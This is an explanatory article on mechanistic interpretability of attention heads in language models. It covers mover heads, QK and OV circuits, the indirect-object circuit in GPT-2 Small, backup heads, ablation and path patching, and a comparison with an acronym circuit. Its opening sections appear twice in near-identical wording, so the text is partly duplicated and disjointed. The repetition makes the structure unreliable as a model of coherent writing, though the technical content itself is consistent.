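# Mover heads: how attention heads copy information between positions, and whether one head serves several tasks

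## How an attention head moves information between positions

A mover head is a component of a language model that copies a word from earlier in a text into the model's prediction of the next word. It is a type of attention head, a component that carries information from one place in a text to another inside a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. For example, GPT-2 Small, an early and much-studied OpenAI model, continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A few mover heads in its later layers copy the name into the prediction. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour through the model and called these components name mover heads.

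Many tasks besides this one consist of finding an earlier word and repeating it, such as choosing an item from a list, finishing a phrase that has occurred before, or answering a question from a passage. A model has a fixed number of heads, so a head that copies names in one task may well copy colours or letters in another. If it does, an explanation of one task helps researchers understand the next, and they don't have to start again each time. Mechanistic interpretability studies such questions by examining a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour. It usually explains a behaviour by identifying a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation, made up of some of the components and the connections among them, that jointly contribute to a behaviour.

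### From tokens to output scores

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A common word is usually one token, but a leading space can affect how the word is split. For example, " Ralph" can be a single token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph". When a word is a single token, copying it means copying one token, so experimenters tend to choose names, colours and letters that are single tokens.

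The model assigns each token a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total kept separately for each position in the text. Components read from the stream and add their results to it. Each result stays in the stream for all later components, unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

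Two kinds of component add to the vector at each position. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at one position and adds the result there. An attention head also reads from other positions. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform it or retrieve facts. An MLP cannot read from other positions, so if the word "Mary" near the start of a sentence affects the prediction at the end, at least one attention head must have carried that information forward.

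At the last position, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix, which yields one output score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. This arrangement suits analysis because the final vector is a sum of component outputs and the unembedding is linear, so each logit is also a sum, with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original token vector (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). However, the model rescales the vector just before the unembedding (layer normalisation), by an amount that depends on everything in the stream. For a single input, researchers usually treat that amount as a constant.

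### The equation for one head

At position i, an attention head adds to the residual stream the vector

output_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, summed over all positions j up to and including i.

Here x_j is the residual-stream vector at position j. The number A_ij is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and the matrix W_OV converts what is present at j into what the head writes at i. The shares come from a second formula,

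A_ij = softmax over j of (x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d_head).

The head multiplies the vector at the reading position by one matrix to form a query, and the vector at each earlier position by another to form a key. The dot product of a query and a key is the score for that pair of positions, which the head divides by the square root of d_head, its internal dimension. The softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving positive shares that sum to one. W_QK combines the query and key matrices. W_OV combines a value matrix, which compresses x_j into the head's smaller internal space, with an output matrix, which expands the result back to the size of the stream.

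Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the attention shares mix information across positions without changing the content of each vector, while W_OV changes that content in the same way at every position. They call the part that produces the shares the QK circuit and the part that determines what the head writes the OV circuit. Researchers can therefore study where a head reads separately from what it writes.

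The justification is a thought experiment. Suppose we run the model once and record every head's attention shares, then run it again, forcing each head to use the recorded shares. If the model consists only of attention heads, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, which is comparatively easy to inspect. All the nonlinearity of such a model is in how it computes the attention shares.

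This split means that once a head has given a source position a certain share of attention, its effect on the output depends only on the source, not on which position is attending or why. Elhage and colleagues found that this is a defect in small models. A head that attends back to "keep" and promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the words it promotes cannot depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at". The same limitation is useful for copying, since a head that copies whatever it attends to needs no separate machinery for each task, as long as something else directs its attention.

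Attention heads in different layers affect one another through the residual stream. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) briefly defines these interactions, following Elhage and colleagues.

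## How an attention head moves information between positions

A mover head is an attention head that copies a word from earlier in a text into a language model's prediction of the next word. Attention heads are components that carry information from one place in a text to another inside a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. GPT-2 Small, an early and much-studied OpenAI model, continues the opening "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and a few mover heads in its later layers supply the name. Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced this behaviour through the model in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) and called these components name mover heads.

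Many other tasks also involve picking out an earlier word and repeating it, such as choosing an item from a list or answering a question from a passage. A model has a fixed number of heads, so a head that copies names in one task may well copy colours or letters in another. If it does, explaining one task tells researchers something about the next, and they don't have to start again each time. Mechanistic interpretability studies such questions by examining a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour. Researchers in this field usually explain behaviour in terms of circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation, made up of components and the connections among them that jointly contribute to a behaviour.

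### From tokens to output scores

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which had about 50,000 tokens in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A common word is usually one token, but the space before it affects how it is split. For example, " Ralph" with its leading space can be a single token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph". Wang and colleagues used only names, places and objects that are exactly one token, so that copying a name means copying one token.

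The model assigns each token a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. From then on, each position has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Components read from the stream and add their results to it. Each addition stays there for all later components, unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) and attention heads are the two kinds of component that add to the vector at each position. An MLP transforms only the vector at one position and adds the result there, while an attention head also reads from other positions. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform it or retrieve facts. If the word "Mary" near the start of a sentence affects the prediction at the end, at least one attention head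 must therefore have carried that information forward.

At the last position, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains why this arrangement suits analysis. The final vector is a sum of component outputs and the unembedding is linear, so each logit is also a sum, with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original token vector. However, layer normalisation rescales the vector just before the unembedding, by an amount that depends on everything in the stream. For a single input, researchers usually treat this amount as a constant.

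### The equation for one head

At position i, an attention head adds to the residual stream the vector

output_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, summed over all positions j up to and including i.

Here x_j is the residual-stream vector at position j. The number A_ij is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and the matrix W_OV converts what is present at j into what the head writes at i. The shares come from a second formula,

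A_ij = softmax over j of (x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d_head).

The head multiplies the vector at the reading position by one matrix to form a query, and the vector x_j at each available position j by another to form a key. The dot product of the query and a key is the score for that pair of positions. The head divides the scores by the square root of its internal dimension, d_head. The softmax then raises e to the power of each scaled score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive shares that sum to one. W_QK combines the query and key matrices. W_OV combines a value matrix, which compresses x_j into the head's smaller internal space, with an output matrix, which expands the result back to the size of the residual stream.

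Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the two formulas have separate functions. The attention shares mix information across positions without changing the content of each vector, while W_OV changes the content in the same way at every position. They call the part that produces the shares the QK circuit and the part that determines what the head writes the OV circuit. This separation lets researchers study where a head reads independently of what it writes.

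The justification is a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record every head's attention shares, then run again with each head forced to use the recorded shares. In an attention-only model, ignoring layer normalisation, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, which is comparatively easy to inspect. The model's only other nonlinearity is in how the attention shares are computed.

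Because of this split, once a head has given a source position a certain share of attention, its effect on the output depends only on the source. Elhage and colleagues found that this causes errors in small models. A head that attends back to "keep" and promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the words it promotes can't depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at". The same limitation is useful for copying, because a head that copies whatever it attends to needs no separate machinery for each task, as long as something else directs its attention.

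Earlier heads often influence where a later head attends and what it moves, through what they write to the residual stream. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) classifies these interactions by where the earlier head's output enters the later head. In V-composition it enters the value, which changes what the later head moves. In Q-composition and K-composition it enters the query or the key, which changes where the later head attends. The separation of reading from writing therefore holds within one head but not across a circuit, because what one head writes can determine where another reads.

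Barez and colleagues mention that Llama 3, a newer model, uses grouped-query attention, a variant in which several heads share one set of keys and values but keep their own queries and output matrices. The heads in a group therefore share part of their OV circuit, but the two formulas still describe each head.

### A worked example

Suppose a mover head at the last position of a sentence attends appreciably to only two earlier tokens, "Mary" and "John". If their scores after division by √d_head are 3 for Mary and 1 for John, the softmax gives Mary a weight of e³/(e³ + e¹) ≈ 20.1/(20.1 + 2.7) ≈ 0.88 and John a weight of about 0.12.

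For the OV circuit, we assume that the stream holds each name as a unit vector, that the two vectors are orthogonal, and that the unembedding reads each name's logit along that name's vector. In a real model, the direction for "this token is Mary" differs from the direction for "output Mary", and the OV circuit has to translate between them. If the OV circuit doubles the vector of the attended name, the head adds 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 to Mary's logit and 2 × 0.12 = 0.24 to John's. The difference of 1.52 multiplies the odds of "Mary" against "John" by e^1.52, or about 4.6.

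The head has also raised John's logit, so it favors one name over the other only because it attends to them unequally. Had both scores been 3, each name would have received half the attention and each logit would have risen by 1. The head would have copied just as much without affecting the choice between the names. Whatever lowered John's score from 3 to 1 is therefore as much a part of the explanation as the copying. In GPT-2 Small, inhibition heads do most of this lowering. Their outputs enter the mover heads' queries and reduce attention to the repeated name.

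If we reverse the sign of W_OV and keep the same attention weights, the head adds −1.76 to Mary's logit and −0.24 to John's, which changes the difference between them by −1.52. This is a negative mover head, which attends to the same positions but lowers the logits of the tokens there.

A second task might replace the names with the colour words "red" and "blue", in a text where "blue" is the right continuation. The head's matrices are fixed after training, but other components have written different information to the residual stream at the last position, which changes the query. If the scores are now 1 for red and 3 for blue, the head adds 0.24 to red and 1.76 to blue. A reused head would keep the doubling, but the attended token would vary, and so might the set of earlier heads that produced the query.

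The example assumes that the OV circuit doubles colours as well as names, which isn't guaranteed. A head's internal space is small, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so W_OV must discard most of what the residual stream contains. It could preserve the directions for names and shrink those for colours to almost zero. Such a head might give "blue" 0.88 of its attention and still add almost nothing to the logit for "blue".

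### Elementary kinds of movement

Researchers label a head by layer and number, counting both from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head of the tenth layer. A few types of head recur often enough to have names.

A previous-token head attends to the position just before the current one and records which token is there. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of informal research notes, restates the 2021 framework in terms of features, which are representations of properties in the stream. In this notation, a previous-token head turns a feature X into prev(X), "the previous token was X". Wang and colleagues found that heads 2.2 and 4.11 of GPT-2 Small act as previous-token heads even on random tokens. The label is somewhat idealised, though. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports at least weak previous-token behaviour in most heads of one layer, and the strongest of them puts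 only around 60% of its attention on the previous token.

A duplicate-token head attends from a token to an earlier occurrence of the same token. Its output can signal that the token is repeated, and Wang and colleagues hypothesized that it also signals where the first occurrence was. They confirmed the attention pattern on random sequences but did not examine the OV matrices to check what these heads write.

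Induction heads continue repeated sequences. If a text contains A B and later A again, the head attends from the second A to B and raises B's logit. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which has already recorded at B's position that the preceding token was A. The induction head forms its query from the current A, and this query matches the key computed from that record, which is an example of K-composition. Elhage and colleagues tested this on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions.

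A mover head has the same kind of OV circuit, which in Anthropic's notation maps X to say(X), a feature that causes the model to output X. An induction head finds its source by a fixed rule, matching the current token to an earlier occurrence, whereas a mover head attends to whichever candidate best matches its query, which depends on the output of other heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a measurement consistent with this difference, ranking heads by how far their attention departs from what token types alone would predict. The heads that copy, name movers and three induction heads, rank high, while the duplicate-token and previous-token heads that feed them rank near the bottom.

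The division between matching and copying also appears in masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks using text on both sides rather than writing from left to right. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) analyses six of these models. In their induction heads, the term that matches neighbouring tokens contributes between 2.7 and 8.3 to the attention score, and every other term stays below 2.4. Copying through the OV circuit is less consistent. Across the whole vocabulary, one representative head made the copied token the top-scoring output for only about one source token in five.

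Elhage and colleagues raised the question of how strictly to define copying but left it open. They multiplied the embedding, the OV matrix and the unembedding into one large table that gives the effect of each source token on each output token, and took mostly positive eigenvalues as a sign of copying. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that a group of tokens raises its own logits. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copy. But a head whose table has only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens when it attends to them, so the test shows copying only on average. These exceptions matter for a claim that one head is reused across tasks, since they could include the tokens of a second task.

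Some heads move information without copying a token. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that pick up a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose a pronoun or conjugate a verb. Ferrando and colleagues include successor heads in their catalogue. When such a head attends to "Monday", it raises the score of "Tuesday", and when it attends to "one", it raises the score of "two". Both kinds of head pass on an attribute or the result of a computation, and the attended token's own score need not rise. A test that checks only whether the attended token is among the top outputs would miss them.

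A head can also move information about a position. The inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small pass on two signals about the repeated name: its identity and the position of its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing the inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Normally, the model's logit for the right name was 3.55 higher than its logit for the wrong one. Inverting the identity signal alone reduced this gap to 1.77, while inverting the position signal alone reduced it to −0.99, so that the model preferred the wrong name. The position signal works as a pointer to a place in the sentence and doesn't specify which name is there. In principle, a pointer could therefore serve a sentence about colours as well as one about names, which a signal for "John" could not.

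### Measuring what a head does

The gap in that experiment is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. A single logit is hard to interpret because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Taking the difference removes any such shared amount. It also cancels effects that help both candidates equally, such as a general push towards names. Across 100,000 two-name sentences, GPT-2 Small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. However, the measure depends on which wrong answer is chosen, and a head that helps the model predict a name, but not which name, can score zero.

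Each logit is a sum of contributions from the model's components, and direct logit attribution calculates a component's contribution by multiplying its output by the token's unembedding vector. Ferrando and colleagues show how to divide a head's contribution further, by source position. In the worked example, the contribution of 1.76 to Mary's logit comes from the position of "Mary". The method measures only direct effects, so it may assign almost no contribution to an inhibition head that acts through a mover head's query, even if the result depends heavily on that inhibition head.

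Ablating a component means removing its contribution and measuring how performance changes. The simplest version sets the component's output to zero, but later components may rely on its average value, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They instead replaced each output with its average over sentences of the same form containing three unrelated names. This removes information about which name a head was carrying while keeping the information that it was carrying one. Even a careful ablation can understate a head's role. When they removed all three main name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

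Path patching measures the effect of a single connection, from a sender to a receiver. It uses two inputs, for instance the original sentence and one with different names. The researcher first runs the model on both and stores the activations. The researcher then reruns the original sentence, replacing the sender's output with its output from the altered sentence and freezing every other head at its original output. This run shows what input the receiver would now get. In a last run on the original sentence, the researcher inserts that input at the receiver and lets everything after it recompute. If the logit difference drops, the connection carried information used in the task. Simple activation patching, by contrast, replaces a component's output and lets every later component respond, so it measures the total effect over all routes. In Wang and colleagues' version of path patching, a "direct"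 connection may still pass through MLPs, which the procedure recomputes.

The Jaccard index compares two whole circuits by dividing the number of components they share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 heads with 15 in common score 15/25, or 0.6. The score also depends on the circuits' sizes, so a circuit of ten heads that lies wholly inside a circuit of forty scores only 0.25. The index is hard to interpret without knowing what was counted. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, apply the same ratio to the tokens on which pairs of weight components are active, where a low value is desirable because it indicates little redundancy.

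### Three senses of reuse

The statement that two tasks use the same head can mean at least three things, and each calls for different evidence.

The weakest form of the claim that one head serves two tasks is shared importance, meaning that removing the head lowers performance on both. Ablation or patching in both tasks can establish this, preferably with a comparison against other heads, since removing almost any component may do slight damage. A high Jaccard index between two circuits is the same kind of evidence for many heads at once, but it doesn't show what any of them does. A polysemantic head, one with several unrelated roles, could be essential to both tasks for different reasons. A head can also do its usual work in a task yet appear dispensable, because backup heads compensate when it is removed.

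It is a stronger claim that the head performs the same operation in both tasks, meaning that it does the same thing to whatever it attends to. For a mover head, this claim requires evidence about both what the head attends to and what it writes, using the tokens of each task. Wang and colleagues' tests on the first task can serve as a template. They plotted a head's attention to a name against the strength of its output in that name's direction, and found correlations above 0.81. They also computed a copy score by passing the stream's content at a name's position through the head's OV matrix, as if the head attended to nothing else, and counting how often that name appeared among the top five outputs. Their three name mover heads scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the matrix, negative mover heads scored 98%, compared with 12%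 for an average head.

To extend the claim to colours or letters, a researcher would have to repeat both tests on them, because neither test is enough alone. The copy score measures what a head would write if it attended fully to a token, so a head with a perfect score might never attend to a colour in practice. The attention pattern does not show what the head writes.

A head has shared control across two tasks if the same mechanism directs its attention in both. In the worked example, the head copied "Mary" in one task and "blue" in the other. This shared operation does not imply shared control, because the head would have copied the same words whether one inhibition signal shaped both queries or two unrelated mechanisms did. To show shared control, researchers need to use path patching into the head's query in each task and find the same earlier heads both times. A more demanding test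 is to insert the controlling signal from one task into the other and check whether the head's attention shifts as predicted.

Cao and colleagues split the weight matrices of GPT-2 Small into 442,368 components and identified a pair in the query and key matrices of inhibition head 8.6. Deleting that pair substantially reduced the head's attention to the repeated name. Their analysis also links the output of 8.6 to the queries of both the name mover heads and the negative mover heads, so one signal appears to control heads with opposite effects. The deletion tests the mechanism inside 8.6 and gives less direct support for its links to those later heads. All of this evidence comes from the two-name sentences, and testing whether the same signal controls the same heads in a second task would take a separate experiment.

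## GPT-2 Small: heads that copy names and heads that copy letters

The circuit that Wang and colleagues traced for the two-name sentences contains 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, which are arranged in 12 layers of 12. Two years later, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, traced a circuit of eight heads that predicts three-letter acronyms. Both groups studied the same trained weights, so head 9.9 is the same head in both circuits. Comparing the circuits is therefore a simple first test of whether a head that copies names also copies something else.

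### The indirect object task

Wang and colleagues call their task indirect object identification, or IOI. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject of the main clause and Mary, who receives the drink, is its indirect object. A model can find the answer by listing the names so far, removing any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. The researchers generated their sentences from 15 templates, filled with names from a list of 100 and with common places and objects. The repeated name comes first in some sentences and second in others, so a model could not succeed by always choosing the first name.

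Each sentence has a partner with the same wording but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Laura gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so either Anna or Peter could come next. These partners supply the altered activations for path patching and the averages that replace a head's output in ablation. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which helps solve the task. The researchers averaged within each template separately because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

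On the original sentences, GPT-2 Small almost always gives the right name a higher probability than the repeated one. The mean logit difference between the two names is 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. However, the right name gets an average probability of only 49%, so most of the remaining probability goes to words other than the repeated name.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, let the model continue 300 IOI prompts and accepted an answer only if its first word was the right name. Under this scoring, a continuation such as "the" counts as a failure, as does the wrong name. GPT-2 Small succeeded on 79.7% of the prompts. It failed on 42 of the 45 in which the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. The effect persisted when they sampled new prompts, with failure rates on "the keys" between 75% and 93% across five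 batches. The IOI circuit explains how the model chooses between two names, but not whether it will output a name at all.

### Tracing the circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards, path-patching the direct route from each head at the last position to the output. Only a few heads in the later layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, so these heads, the name movers, push the output towards the right name. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so these two heads push the output away from the right name, and the researchers called them negative name movers.

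The researchers next looked for what directs the name movers to "Mary". At Mary's position, the model has not yet processed the second "John", so the key there can hold little information about which name will recur. They therefore examined the query, which the name movers form at the last position. Four heads affect it strongly: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When the researchers patched the routes from all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". These four heads, called inhibition heads, attend mainly to the second "John", with an average attention of 0.51, and pass on which name it is and where it first occurred.

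The inhibition heads attend very little to the first "John", so earlier heads must have moved information about its position to the second. Path patching into the inhibition heads' values identified four such heads. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, are duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John", as induction heads do. Path patching into these two heads' keys identified 2.2 and 4.11, the previous-token heads that record at "went" that the preceding word was "John".

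Three more heads act on the inhibition heads' keys. Their attention is more spread out, so Wang and colleagues call 0.10 a fuzzy duplicate-token head and 5.8 and 5.9 fuzzy induction heads. For example, 5.8 gives "went" less than 0.1 of its attention, though only the first token in the text gets more. The backup heads described below complete the circuit.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
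|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" |
| Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
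| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute to the output mainly when the name movers are missing |

In a repeated sequence, an induction head at the second "John" would raise the logit of "went". In the IOI circuit, its output instead signals to the inhibition heads that "John" is a repeat and where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues confirmed that heads 5.5 and 6.9 also behave as ordinary induction heads on repeated random tokens, but did not work out how the same output signals position. Later components can therefore use a head's output for something else even when its attention pattern stays the same.

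If GPT-2 Small finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should make the task harder. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time. When the inserted sentence was about John, the logit difference was 3.64 and the model preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time, so the extra length did not cause the errors. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

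All 26 components of the circuit are attention heads, and the researchers left the MLPs intact while studying them. But ablating the first MLP alone reverses the sign of the logit difference, and ablating all the others together lowers it to −1.1. The circuit describes how information moves between positions, and it relies on MLPs whose role in the task remains largely unexplained.

### Testing whether name movers copy

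Calling these heads "movers" implies that they attend to the right name and that they copy whatever they attend to. Across the IOI sentences, the three heads' attention to the right name averages 0.59.

Part of the evidence for the second claim is that a head's attention to a name correlates strongly with its output in the direction of that name's logit. Wang and colleagues measured this for both the repeated name and the correct one. A head that simply wrote the correct answer would not write the repeated name when attending to it, but these heads do.

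The copy score tests the same claim using the head's weights. Wang and colleagues took the vector for each name from the residual stream just after the first MLP. They passed it through the head's OV matrix, the final layer normalisation and the unembedding, then checked whether the name was among the top five outputs. All three name movers score above 95%. GPT-2 Small's vocabulary is so large that a name would almost never reach the top five by chance.

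The score assumes full attention. It also depends on the name's rank rather than the size of its logit, so a head with a very weak output could still score 100%. The test uses the residual stream after the first MLP, whereas a head in layer 9 reads a stream to which eight more layers have added. If those layers change how the model represents the name, the score won't reflect it. The correlation test covers these gaps because it uses the attention and outputs of real runs. Both tests use only names, but Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-2 Small on sequences of 100 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once, and measured how much every head contributed to the logit of the correct next token. Most of the name movers and backup name movers raised that logit, and the negative name movers lowered it. The tokens came from the whole vocabulary, so these heads apparently copy more than names.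 However, the result is an average over tokens, so it doesn't show how well any one head copies a particular kind of token.

### Backup name movers and the trouble with ablation

Most classes in the circuit contain several heads with similar roles. Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any, and to their surprise the model still performed the task. When they repeated the path patching on the ablated model, other heads now directly affected the output. They kept eight, using a 2% cut-off that they describe as arbitrary, and named them backup name mover heads.

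Four of the eight heads, 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10, attend and write much as the name movers do. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first occurrence of the repeated name and copies that name. Head 9.7 attends to the second occurrence. According to the main text it copies the name there, but according to the appendix its output is negative. The negative name movers also contribute to the recovery, because after the ablation they push less strongly against the correct name, and 10.7 starts to push towards it.

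This compensation makes ablation a poor test of whether a model uses a head. An appendix to *Interpretability in the Wild* gives an example, measured on the circuit alone with every other head ablated. The logit difference starts at 2.62. Removing 9.9 lowers it to 2.26, and removing 10.0 as well lowers it to 1.91, but removing 9.6 too raises it to 2.11. That last step makes 9.6 seem to harm the task, although it is one of the three heads with the largest positive effect in the intact model. Path patching from a head to the output avoids this problem because it freezes the other heads, so they cannot compensate.

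Wang and colleagues guessed that the model has backup heads because of dropout, but they did not test this. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, so it favours models that can work with parts missing.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that backup heads do not switch on at all. Instead of deleting an earlier component's signal, they vary its strength and measure a later component's contribution at each level. A component that waits for a failure should contribute a constant amount until the signal drops past some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues instead find an approximately straight line:

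contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the distinguishing information is gone and −1 when it is reversed. "Own" is the part that does not depend on the signal, and γ is a fixed slope for each component. If γ is negative, the component already opposes the signal in the intact model, and weakening the signal reduces that opposition. For example, if own is 0.2 and γ is −0.3, the component contributes −0.1 in the intact model and 0.2 once the signal is gone. This would look like a backup starting to work, even though the component responds to the signal in the same way as before.

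Most of the evidence for this comes from four larger models that judge whether statements are true. In the IOI circuit, Ahmad and colleagues could reach ten heads with their intervention. Seven followed the line, all with a negative slope, and three did not, so the result supports their explanation for much of the circuit.

### How well the circuit passes its own checks

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for their circuit. Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the whole model. When they ablated every head outside the circuit, the logit difference fell by 0.46, which leaves 87% of the model's 3.56. (The appendix starts the circuit from 2.62 instead of the 3.10 that this figure implies, and does not explain the gap.)

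Faithfulness alone is a weak test, because a model may have two parallel routes to the same answer, and a circuit containing only one would perform well while omitting half the mechanism. The researchers checked this by comparing their full 26-head circuit with a 13-head version that left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and the fuzzy heads. The smaller circuit differed from the whole model by only 0.1, so it was at least as faithful as the full circuit.

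The completeness criterion is meant to catch such omissions. It requires the circuit and the whole model to remain similar when the same heads are removed from both. There are too many combinations to test them all, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. The circuit and the model stayed close when random sets of heads or whole classes were removed. The third method was a greedy search that added heads to the removed set one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, and the circuit failed on the sets it found. The largest gap was 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. One set combined two name movers (9.6 and 9.9) with two induction heads (5.5 and 5.8) and a previous-token head (2.2). Because these sets mix classes, they don't reveal any obvious missing part. The 13-head circuit did about as badly in this search.

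Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make its effect visible. All 26 passed, but some barely. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, for instance, each change the logit difference by about 1% of the model's original value, from 0.45 to 0.41. The criterion counts changes in either direction, so 9.6 passes because of the rise from 1.91 to 2.11 described above.

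The scores depend on how the test is set up. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. The choices include whether to replace a head's whole output or only single connections, what to replace it with, and at which positions. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads. Miller and colleagues varied these choices on the IOI circuit and two others, and concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the method as well as the circuit. The 87% is therefore a result for one particular test, and comparing it with a percentage from another study is risky.

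It is also unclear how much the circuit depends on this particular model. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 Small with five models that share its architecture and differ from one another only in their random training seed. All six solve IOI with an accuracy between 98.9% and 99.8%. The researchers tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads in each model to find the smallest one that carries the answer. A subset carries the answer if replacing its heads' outputs with those from a different prompt usually makes the model give that prompt's answer. GPT-2 Small needed three heads and each of the other five needed two. With a success threshold of 95%, the number varied even among those five, with some needing two heads and others three.

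These small numbers are consistent with Wang and colleagues' 26 heads, because the heads that carry the final answer are only part of the mechanism that computes it. They also mean that two models can be equally good at a task but divide the work differently among their heads, so a claim about head 9.9 of GPT-2 Small may not apply to another model of the same design.

### A second task: three-letter acronyms

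García-Carrasco and colleagues studied prompts such as "The Cane Knee Lender (", which GPT-2 Small should continue with "CKL". The model predicts the letters one after another, so each prompt contains three copying problems. The researchers built 800 prompts from unusual combinations of common nouns so that the model could not have memorised the acronyms.

They selected words whose first letter the tokeniser separates from the rest. "Cane" becomes " C", with its leading space, followed by "ane". The letter in the acronym is the token "C", without a space, so to predict it a head has to read " C" and raise the logit of "C". This differs slightly from copying a name, where a head can raise the logit of the same token it reads.

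Performance is the logit of the right letter minus the highest logit among the other capital letters, and GPT-2 Small averages 2.22. This figure is not comparable with the 3.56 for IOI, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of one other name chosen in advance.

To find the circuit, García-Carrasco and colleagues used activation patching with three kinds of altered prompt. In the first, they replaced the word whose initial the model had to predict. Patching the residual stream showed that information about the initial moves to the last position from layer 8 onwards. Four heads (8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4) were important for all three letters. From the last position, they attend more to the initial of the right word than to the other initials. The researchers call these letter mover heads. Patching the MLPs had little effect.

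The second kind of prompt replaced the words before the current one. The effects were much smaller and came from two groups of heads. Heads 1.0, 2.2 and 4.11 behave like previous-token heads, although not very precisely, and pass information about one word's initial to the next word. Heads 5.8, 8.11 and 10.10 then move it to the last position. The third kind of prompt changed the acronym letters already written, which lowered performance more. The model evidently tracks its place mainly from the last letter it wrote, which carries much the same information as the earlier words.

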